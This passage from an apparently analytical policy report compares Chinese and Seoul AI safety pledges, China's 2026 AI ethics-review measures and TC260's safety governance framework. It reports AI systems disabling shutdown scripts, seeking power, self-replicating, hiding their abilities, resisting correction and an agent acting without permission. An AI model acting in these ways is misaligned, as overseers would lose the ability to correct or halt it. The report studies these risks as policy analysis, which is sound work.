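Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives an untrained person real help in growing a dangerous virus. If the company signed the Seoul text, it should already have decided how much help would be intolerable, and it has promised not to release the model if its safeguards cannot bring the risk below that level. A company that signed only the AIIA text should have a safety team, a process for handling the risk and a public account of the model's limits, but it could do all this and still release the model. It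 might not have run the test at all, because the AIIA commitment on testing does not name biology.

The Seoul text has a gap on open-source release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Protecting unreleased weights from theft does not address this risk. Several of the Chinese signatories publish their best models this way, so a clause on open-source precautions was a sensible addition, but it specifies only "appropriate" precautions, so each company can choose its own.

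### Evidence of borrowing

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, citing their similar promises and sometimes identical language. Consistent with this, the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Zhipu later signed both texts.

The AIIA and Seoul pledges could share wording because both drew on promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. Both pledges commit signatories to report a model's capabilities, its limits and the fields it suits, and to use AI to help with great social challenges. The American companies had promised almost the same two things. Their text referred to "society's greatest challenges", and the Seoul text to the world's. The AIIA text has challenges "faced by society", which is slightly closer to the American wording, though a one-word difference proves very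 little.

CAICT's next step is better evidence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. (Concordia AI is a safety organisation in Beijing led by Brian Tse, who had spoken at the 2019 Puerto Rico conference.)

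CAICT's staff presented the two best-known Western frontier safety frameworks to Chinese companies as examples. Those frameworks cover some dangers that alignment researchers study, such as models that can act on their own for long periods, so they could have introduced Chinese companies to some alignment ideas. But the alliance had already written its pledge without thresholds, which are the central idea of both frameworks.

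Singer suggests an economic reason for leaving out red lines. Beijing wanted AI to boost growth and was trying to show that its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies was over, so they might have looked too restrictive. This is plausible, but no drafter has confirmed it. The companies may simply have preferred promises they could keep without delaying a product.

### Do the promises mean the same thing?

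Singer saw the Chinese pledge as part of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. Singer attributed its domestic form to Chinese policymaking, where an idea lasts longer if officials can trace it to Chinese roots, so China often launches its own version of an initiative shortly before joining an international one. In October 2023, for example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. If this pattern held, more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit.

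Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by early 2025, up from one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

Singer also overstates the similarity between the texts by saying that both promise red-teaming for severe threats. The AIIA's commitment on testing does not mention severe threats. This matters for Alex Colville's case against convergence in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), because China's content standards use "red-teaming" for their compulsory bank of test questions. A sample set, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, tests whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville argues that the companies knew what "red-teaming"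 would mean in China when they signed, because drafting of the standards had begun by February 2024.

Neither the pledge nor CAICT's request for reports settles the disagreement. The fields listed for testing in the pledge don't include politics or weapons. In a report to CAICT, a company could have answered the question about evaluation datasets with its bank of political questions, and the question about risk methods with something modelled on Anthropic's policy. A single company can do both kinds of work. Zhipu sends people to international meetings on AI safety and signed the Seoul text, but Colville got a reply from its chatbot that there was "no such thing" as a democratization process in Taiwan.

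Colville is right that the words alone are poor evidence of agreement. Published tests for catastrophic risks would be better evidence.

### The revision of July 2025

A revised pledge came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT again led the work, this time on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutes set up that February as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth changed, and a new seventh committed companies to taking part in international discussions on safety, sharing good practices and helping more people learn to use AI.

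Concordia AI saw slightly more emphasis on frontier safety in the new sixth commitment. Companies now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, though the text defines neither term. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The drafters probably had this kind of misuse in mind.

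CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) also omits the companies' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the only part of the earlier pledge that came close to addressing loss of control. The new text is closer than the 2024 pledge to Western frontier frameworks on misuse, but further from the concerns of alignment research.

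The bilingual release is another case of an English version written for foreigners. In the English, self-discipline helps companies gain "the trust of the international community", but the Chinese has only 社会信任, the trust of society. The English title also puts "security" before "safety", reversing the usual order in the 2024 version, although the Chinese word is *anquan* in both years.

Five more companies joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Concordia AI describes them as joining the original 17, which would include DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) lists DeepSeek as absent from the second round. Both could be true if CAICT kept the original names on its website without asking each company to sign again. No later revision had come to light by early December 2026.

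CAICT's website also summarizes 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail on what any particular company does. CAICT has promised more disclosure and some testing to check that companies follow the commitments.

### What the companies have published

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because an outsider only has to look for the document. In 2025 AI Frontiers judged global compliance patchy and found that none of the Chinese signatories had met their commitments. China's first comprehensive framework of this type came from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, working with Concordia AI, not from any of the companies.

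The Future of Life Institute has given conflicting accounts of whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. Its November 2025 list of Seoul signatories records the framework as published, with implementation in progress, though this entry may be based on Zhipu's own answers to a survey. In a separate comparison of company frameworks from the same period, the institute could not find a public framework from Zhipu, and its next full assessment again found none.

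That assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and is the latest edition. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. The table combines some of their grades with the pledges each company signed.

| Company | Pledge signed | Published framework? | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
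|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Seoul | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Seoul | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Seoul and AIIA | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | AIIA | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Seoul | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | AIIA | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Seoul | No | F | F |

More than a year after the deadline, Zhipu and Mistral still have not published a safety framework, which was the simplest of their Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published one either, but they never promised to. They did promise, in the AIIA commitments, to disclose their safety measures, but the wording is so loose on this point that a short summary might be enough.

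The grades reflect what companies disclose more than what they do. The institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey; Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese firms by American disclosure norms. It still attributed the three Chinese companies' ratings more to their regulatory environment than to their own leadership. Reviewers called leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". China's regulator checks models before launch, but those checks focus on content and would not necessarily catch a dangerous capability.

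Alibaba did better in some areas. Reviewers found its models stronger than expected on safety benchmarks, and thought it more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against users' intentions. They also credited it with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent had acted without permission. In the safety report accompanying its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, similar to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither company has said in advance what results would lead it to withhold a model.

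Zhipu's public position on AI safety is stronger than its written safety plans. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, reported that Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risk. In July 2026 the index's reviewers still gave Zhipu an F for existential safety, the same grade as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Mistral.

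### How the Western signatories kept their word

Voluntary promises drew doubts from the start. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that four leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, according to Politico, three had not yet given it access. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text, especially the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said regulation would have to follow.

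Most of the large Western developers published frameworks, and some of these affected how the companies worked. Anthropic's policy in late 2025 required full testing of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic improvements) or six months of further fine-tuning. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided whether the model needed stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an early warning for its ability to help with hacking. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards, although the model had not reached the actual threshold. The AIIA pledge has no comparable triggers for testing or safeguards.

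Other frameworks had less effect. The institute found that xAI's safeguards did not correspond to its thresholds, and reviewers in 2026 called those thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked them to release decisions. Meta had not updated the safety documentation for Llama 4 Maverick to reflect the company's new framework. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisory group. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company. Seoul signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment, but the text leaves unclear whether internal use counts as deployment.

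The larger failure is that companies have weakened their promises to pause. The reviewers found that Anthropic was not the only one to do so. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That view is a little too pessimistic, because California has a law on safety frameworks.

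The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above the thresholds has no exception for competition. A company that deploys such a model because a rival has done so would therefore break the spirit of the promise, and arguably its letter. The company could cite another sentence in its defense, which lets signatories change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs as long as they explain the change publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish their revised frameworks.

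## Ethics review of AI research, from the 2022 opinions to the 2026 measures

Chinese AI developers must also get approval from an ethics committee before starting a project that carries ethical risks, and they cannot drop this duty when a competitor pulls ahead. The science ministry and nine other bodies introduced the requirement for all the sciences in 2023, and in spring 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments issued a version for AI.

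### From opinions to procedure

The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council started the process in March 2022 with their Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. *China Releases Draft AI Technology Ethics Rules for Public Comment*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the opinions as the country's first programmatic document on the subject. The opinions set five principles for every field: promote human well-being, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, keep risks reasonable, and be open and transparent. They also called for a national society for science ethics. Xinhua reported its founding at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026.

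The trial review measures of 2023 added committees, forms and deadlines. Ten bodies issued them, according to the science ministry's notice, including the health commission and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in AGORA's text, require organisations that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI to have an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

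The industry ministry published draft measures covering only AI in August 2025. The final measures came out on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), and took effect immediately. The ministry describes the 2023 measures as the general rules and the new ones as adapting them to AI. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the ministry's sector, gave Yao (2026) much the same description of the new measures in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*.

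Both sets of measures came out with notices, so they probably rank below departmental rules and cannot create penalties of their own.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

Eleven bodies put their names to the draft translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Ten issued the final text, which has the same 37 articles in the same order but differs in several places.

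| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that must have one under the 2023 measures |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those of intended use, misuse and abuse | Those of the expected application |
| Review criteria | Fairness; controllability; transparency; accountability; a fifth that combined staff qualifications with social value | Human well-being; fairness; controllability; transparency; traceable responsibility; privacy |
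| Service centres | May carry out both first and second reviews | May do both, but not for the same project |
| Laws used for penalties | Law on scientific progress "and other laws" | The same, plus the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The change to the risk assessment matters most, because an applicant can now meet the written requirements without discussing how criminals might use a model. A committee can still ask about this, since the measures cover risks to life and health in general. The ministry's explanation gives no reason for the change. Companies may have complained that nobody can list every possible abuse of a general-purpose model, or the drafters may have considered misuse a matter for security regulators.

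The final text also dropped two principles that were in the draft, respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability. It lists the five principles from the 2022 opinions, in the same order, followed by "protect privacy and security" and "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". Those two phrases exactly match the Chinese wording of the committee's 2021 norms. These parts of the norms now have some force, because an ethics committee can reject a project that doesn't meet them.

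### How a review works

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has a full translation of the final measures. They leave some details to the 2023 measures, so the procedure below combines the two.

1. The project leader considers whether the work could pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. If so, the leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee. It must have at least seven members, including experts in AI, ethics and law and people from outside the organisation.
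2. An organisation without a suitable committee hires a service centre, which a local government or a ministry sets up at an existing institution. Developers with no employer must use a service centre too.
3. The application has three parts. The research plan explains how the algorithms work, where the data come from, who pays and who will use the product. The second part assesses the ethical risks and sets out how the team will monitor them and respond to an emergency, and the third is a signed promise to follow the ethics rules.
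4. At least five committee members meet to discuss the project, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. Within 30 days, or longer in complex cases, they approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again.
5. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it has seven working days to decide again.
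6. A project on the national high-risk list also needs a second review. The provincial authorities or a ministry appoint a panel of at least five experts, who have 30 days to check the committee's opinion. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The committee then makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's view.
7. The committee checks on an approved project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the high-risk list, and can suspend or stop it.

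The measures list questions for the committee to consider under each criterion in the first review. On human well-being, the committee asks whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. On fairness and justice, it looks at how the developers chose their training data and what they have done to prevent bias and "algorithmic exploitation". On controllability and trustworthiness, it checks whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

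Three kinds of AI development are on the high-risk list:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, psychological or emotional states, or life and health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

The second item mainly protects political stability, and it could cover nearly any popular chatbot or news feed.

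Two committee members can review a project on their own if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the team has made only minor changes to an approved plan. In a public emergency, the committee normally has 72 hours to complete its review, or 36 if a second review must follow. The 2023 measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse to lower the standards.

Violations include forging review documents, starting without approval and going beyond what the committee approved. Committee members can also face penalties for neglecting their duties or helping applicants falsify documents. The penalties come from other laws. Under the law on scientific and technological progress, authorities can take back public funding, confiscate illegal gains and temporarily exclude offenders from state-funded research. The personal information law allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual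 turnover, but only for mishandling personal data. A private company that skips the review, takes no public money and handles its data lawfully therefore seems to face fairly little risk.

### A companion chatbot under review

Suppose a 40-person firm in Hangzhou wants to build a companion chatbot, an AI character that remembers its users and talks to them every day. The firm plans to adapt an open model using chat logs from an earlier product and sell the service to adults who live alone.

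The firm could hardly argue that the project carries no ethical risk, because Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as increasingly prominent AI risks. With so few staff, the firm would probably hire a service centre instead of forming a committee of seven. Its application would have to explain where the chat logs came from, how the character's memory works, how the firm will notice that a user is becoming dependent, and what the chatbot will do if someone mentions suicide. If the firm wants to test the chatbot on volunteers first, the 2023 measures also require their informed consent.

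The reviewers would ask whether relief from loneliness justifies the risk of dependence, whether users can erase the character's memory or change how it behaves, and whether people agreed to the use of their old chats. They might object to a feature that makes the character plead with users who try to leave. The firm would then have to remove or change the feature and go through the review again. (Geopolitechs' translation calls this outcome "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires a new review.)

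It is less clear whether the firm needs the second review. A companion chatbot strongly affects emotions, so the mention of emotional states fits it very well, but the measures do not define a "human–machine integration system" (人机融合系统). In the 2023 list the phrase comes just after an item on brain implants, so the drafters may have had physical devices in mind. A cautious firm would apply, and the two reviews could take 60 days even if nobody asked for changes.

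The firm may also be able to avoid the second review. Article 26 waives it for projects that already need registration, filing or a licence under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, if those procedures cover ethics. The ministry's explanation describes the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The CAC's filing for public chatbots may qualify, since the generative AI rules tell providers to respect social morality and ethics. If regulators accept the filing, a company could skip the expert panel for a chatbot with a million users, while a university team building a similar system for a small experiment would still need the panel's review. The filing tests a chatbot's content, which would be a poor substitute for review by a panel that includes a psychologist.

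Geopolitechs describes the link the other way round, saying that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. None of the 37 articles requires this, though a regulator could still ask for the proof.

Even a careful committee would have trouble deciding how much dependence is too much, because the measures give no number of hours, psychological test or share of users. Two service centres could reasonably reach opposite decisions on the same chatbot. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, raised the general problem at the new society's first conference, saying that science ethics had plenty of consensus but too little action because its principles lacked concrete standards of measurement, according to Science and Technology Daily.

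### The biomedical ancestry

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. Investigators found he had forged an ethics approval, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. The first violation listed in the 2023 measures is getting approval through fraud or forgery, and their high-risk list includes basic research on altering the genes of human embryos. Xinhua's 2026 report on the founding of the ethics society still listed the gene-edited babies first among the ethical challenges, ahead of AI.

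The evidence is circumstantial, but the scandal probably explains much of why China chose ethics committees as its tool. The 2023 high-risk list has four items from the life sciences and three on AI. The 2025 draft and the 2026 measures repeat the three AI items almost unchanged, so the 2026 categories for high-risk AI research come from a list its drafters wrote mainly with biology and medicine in mind.

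Some of the details come from outside China. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, defines "minimal risk" as no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The 2023 Chinese measures define it as the routine risks of daily life or of a health check-up. Pairing daily life with medical examinations is unusual enough that the Chinese drafters are very unlikely to have come up with it independently. The 2026 measures drop the check-up, a comparison that makes little sense for software, and keep daily life as the standard.

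China's simplified review also resembles the quick procedure under the Common Rule, which lets one or more experienced board members approve low-risk research or minor changes but allows only the full board to reject a project. In China, two members can conduct the simplified review, and a negative opinion sends the project to a full meeting. The 2023 rules on laboratory animals use the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement, which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch published in 1959.

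Judged by rare wording and shared structure, this is the strongest case of Western influence in the Chinese documents so far. But the source is Western research ethics, which is decades older than both AI ethics principles and alignment research. It most likely arrived through medicine, since Chinese hospitals had used ethics committees for years before anyone proposed them for AI.

According to Geopolitechs, the industry ministry said in general terms that the drafters had drawn on domestic and international experience and wanted to match international best practice while suiting China's conditions. In April 2025, four months before the draft, the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute affiliated with the ministry, produced a study of AI ethics governance that covered the EU, the United States and international organisations. It sorted the ethical risks of AI into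 five types: violation of rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control.

The AI-specific parts of the measures show only faint signs of such reading. The EU's AI Act also requires logs, human oversight and robustness, but the Chinese drafters could have taken most of this from the 2021 norms. "Algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨) is a Chinese concern, which Geopolitechs connects with the treatment of ride-hailing and food-delivery workers. Loss of control, the fifth risk in the institute's study, does not appear in the measures. Like the 2021 norms, they are written on the assumption that a system will let people intervene.

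The term "value alignment" (价值对齐) has spread from alignment research to Chinese medical ethics, with a different meaning. In an interview for Zhang Fan (2026), in *AI与伦理*, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University said that developers should aim for value alignment, meaning that the purpose of their research must match human values, for instance by putting patients ahead of profit. An alignment researcher would more likely mean that the trained system's goals must match human values.

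### What the procedure would catch and miss

The nearest Western counterpart in form is the institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people at American universities and hospitals. A laboratory's frontier safety framework is at least as close in purpose, since it also sets conditions for continuing a risky AI project. The table compares how each would handle some typical problems.

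| Problem | Chinese ethics review | US review board | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in a chatbot study do not know the risks | Should catch it, through the consent rules of 2023 | Should catch it | Outside its scope |
| A companion chatbot makes its users dependent | Should consider it; may require a second review | Considers only harm to people in the study | Usually outside its scope |
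| A hiring model discriminates against women | Should catch it under fairness | Usually outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| A model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon | Only if reviewers think to ask | Outside its scope | Should catch it through testing |
| A model hides its abilities or resists correction | No question about it | Outside its scope | Some frameworks test for it |

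American ethics boards do not review most AI development because the Common Rule applies mainly to federally funded or conducted research on people. A private company that trains a model on public text does not need a board's approval. Under the rule, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the research, such as effects on public policy. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed their moods. Researchers at Cornell University helped with the study, but Cornell's board concluded that it did not have to review the work because Facebook had collected the data. The Chinese measures would cover a similar experiment today even if the company had no university partner.

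The Chinese review also covers more everyday harm than a frontier framework does. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but the addition was aimed at severe, large-scale harm, not at harm to a lonely customer who talks to a chatbot all night. The second Chinese review also gives outsiders appointed by the government a say before a project starts.

Chinese ethics review is weaker, however, than the Western frontier frameworks on catastrophic risks. The frameworks require tests, while a Chinese committee reads a plan and an assessment written by the applicant, usually before the model exists. If the trained model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking, the project leader must report the change in risk, but the measures do not require the tests that would reveal it, and the next follow-up could be a year away. A committee also has no threshold at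 which it must stop a project, so the outcome depends heavily on who its members are.

These weaknesses exist partly because ethics committees were designed to protect people in experiments. The industry ministry could fix some of them without a new law, because it can change the high-risk list at any time. Adding models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities would take one sentence, though expert panels would then need people who know how to test for such abilities.

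### The 2026 pilot

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot of the procedure, to run from 1 June to 30 November. According to Xinhua, it began in provinces that already had national pilot zones for AI innovation. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* that each province nominated one or two cities to set up committees and service centres, build a database of cases and help turn successful methods into technical standards. The provinces had to conduct at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects, and the ministry planned to use the experience to revise the list.

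The ministry checked progress every month and offered successful regions publicity, funding and favourable policies. Local officials therefore had a reason to set up committees and produce standards quickly, and perhaps less reason to report that a review had failed. Three expert reviews are too few to show how often a panel would overrule a company's committee.

In late August the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities, The Beijing News reported. No pilot results or cases of a committee rejecting an AI project had come to light by early December 2026. The only evidence on the quality of reviews comes from medicine, where Liu Junrong said that the ability of ethics committees varied widely between institutions and that members did not always know the field they were judging. AI committees are newer, so they are unlikely to be better.

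Chinese experts have so far said more about how the system should develop. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu Yanran, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming called for technical indicators to make abstract principles measurable, and urged companies to work on explainable AI and deepfake detection. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, wanted regulators to tolerate failure so that AI could become a pillar of the economy. Committees will find it hard to satisfy both, because precise indicators leave less room to tolerate failure.

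### The robot guidelines of November 2026

The science ministry has continued to write guidance for particular fields in both medicine and AI. In May 2026 it issued ethical guidelines for human genetic data research that aim to protect participants' rights, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research* (2026). Guidelines for research on intelligent robots followed on 30 November, the day the AI pilot ended.

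Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) lists principles close to those of the AI measures, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability, but some of the requirements are more concrete. Robots must carry an obvious sign that they are robots, and must not imitate people in a way that could mislead anyone. Developers must make it possible for a person to take over and pause, adjust or end what a robot is doing. If the users are children, elderly people or people with disabilities, developers should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. These rules would suit the companion chatbot from Hangzhou, but they would apply to it only if the firm built it into a robot.

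The guidelines are based on "human primacy", which leaves little room for Zeng Yi's idea of people and AI as partners in symbiosis. Their nearest Western counterpart is the set of robotics principles published in 2011 by the EPSRC, a British research council. One of its five rules was that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. The Chinese guidelines contain both ideas, though under separate requirements. The combination is unusual enough to suggest a connection, but the drafters could also have reached it by watching how people treat the companion robots already on sale.

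## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and ways to address them. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has released a new version every September since 2024. Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among the risks. Version 3.0 describes models that disable the script meant to shut them down. It no longer assumes, as the 2026 ethics-review measures do, that an AI system will let people intervene. Of China's official AI documents, the framework is the closest to alignment research.

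The CAC guides the work, but many others contribute. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories and universities. TC260 released that version with the national computer emergency response centre. The official notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical support centre of the CAC. Engineers who follow Western research therefore had a way to influence the text, though nobody has said who wrote which passage.

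### Three classes of risk

TC260 now sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as invented facts, biased training data or a back door in a software library. Application risks arise when people use AI, whether they make mistakes or mean harm. Derivative risks are the wider effects on jobs, energy, education and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

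Version 1.0 had only the first two classes of risk, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* correctly notes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says it had all three, but that version still classed the effects on employment and the danger of self-aware AI as application risks.

The framework lists technical countermeasures to the risks it identifies, followed by broader measures for governments, companies and users. For example, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) includes the risk that AI helps somebody make a chemical weapon. It recommends that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of the training set and be able to trace who uses their systems. It also recommends that the state control which users may adopt AI for which purposes.

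| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Adds derivative | Same three; AI agents and robots get their own headings under application |
| Loss of control | One item under ethical risks | A governing principle | The principle, plus a box on models' unexpected behaviour |
| Grading | Calls for grading AI systems | Three factors and five levels of risk | Same three factors |
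| Guidelines arranged by | Type of organisation or user | Stage of a system's life | Stage of a system's life |
| New appendices | – | Trustworthy AI | Managing the risks of agents |

### An American source for version 1.0

One passage in version 1.0 almost certainly derives from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a class of powerful "dual-use" AI models by the dangers they might pose. The first danger was that a model could make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was that it could enable cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

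Eleven months later TC260 illustrated the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies" with the same two dangers as the American order, in the same sequence. AI might make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It might also help attackers strike "a wide range of potential targets" through "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting". TC260 added missiles and left out radiological weapons, but both texts share the four verbs, the non-experts and the range of targets, which is too much to be a coincidence. A translator who knew the order could have polished the English, but would hardly have invented the examples. TC260 must have worked from the order or from something that repeated it.

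This case is at least as strong as that of the ethics-review rules and the American Common Rule, and here the source is about AI. However, it is safety policy, not part of the 2019 ethics principles or alignment research. TC260 also proposed that AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity be registered with the authorities. It gave no number for that level, whereas the American order and the EU's AI Act had set thresholds for the computing used in training, at 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations respectively.

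The order named a third danger, that a model could evade human control by deceiving people. TC260 did not copy this one but ended its list of ethical risks with its own version, in which AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Acquiring resources and seeking power are standard topics in alignment research. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system would have reason to gather resources and protect itself because both help with almost any goal. Self-awareness plays no part in that argument, so the TC260 list looks like a mixture of research and popular ideas about AI.

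*AI Safety in China* judged that version 1.0 dealt with frontier risks in some depth. That is fair for weapons, but it overstates how well the framework deals with loss of control. The countermeasures for ethical risks are filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, and neither would do much to stop a system that was trying to take over.

### Loss of control becomes a principle

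Version 1.0 had four governing principles. In version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 added a fifth, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily report (Jiang, 2025), quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the change a "major leap". In Wang's view, the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping people in control.

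In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 first calls for human control, with a control system at each critical stage and the final decision left to people. It also calls for value alignment. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator halt a system at once.

TC260 gave the risk more prominence but did not better explain how it would arise. The passage Jiang quotes repeats the list from version 1.0, including self-awareness, and adds that a sudden leap in intelligence might cause the danger. It does not explain what in training could make a model seek power, which an alignment researcher would want to know.

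Version 2.0 was more specific about weapons. TC260 said that broad training data may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that terrorists could obtain more through models that look up documents before answering. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models pick up such knowledge in training. They were less impressed by the treatment of open models. TC260 recognised that criminals could adapt these into "malicious models", but its countermeasure was simply to assess more carefully how flaws spread between models.

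Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the expert commentaries that accompanied version 2.0. He said this version had brought existential risks into policy, and he presented the framework as China "further aligning with international norms". His examples were the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content, where he saw a match with American and European practice. The foreign concepts he named were "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good". "Trustworthy AI" is the central term of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, so his commentary is stronger evidence of borrowing from AI ethics than from alignment research.

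### How the grading works

TC260 grades a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how many people or systems it affects. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

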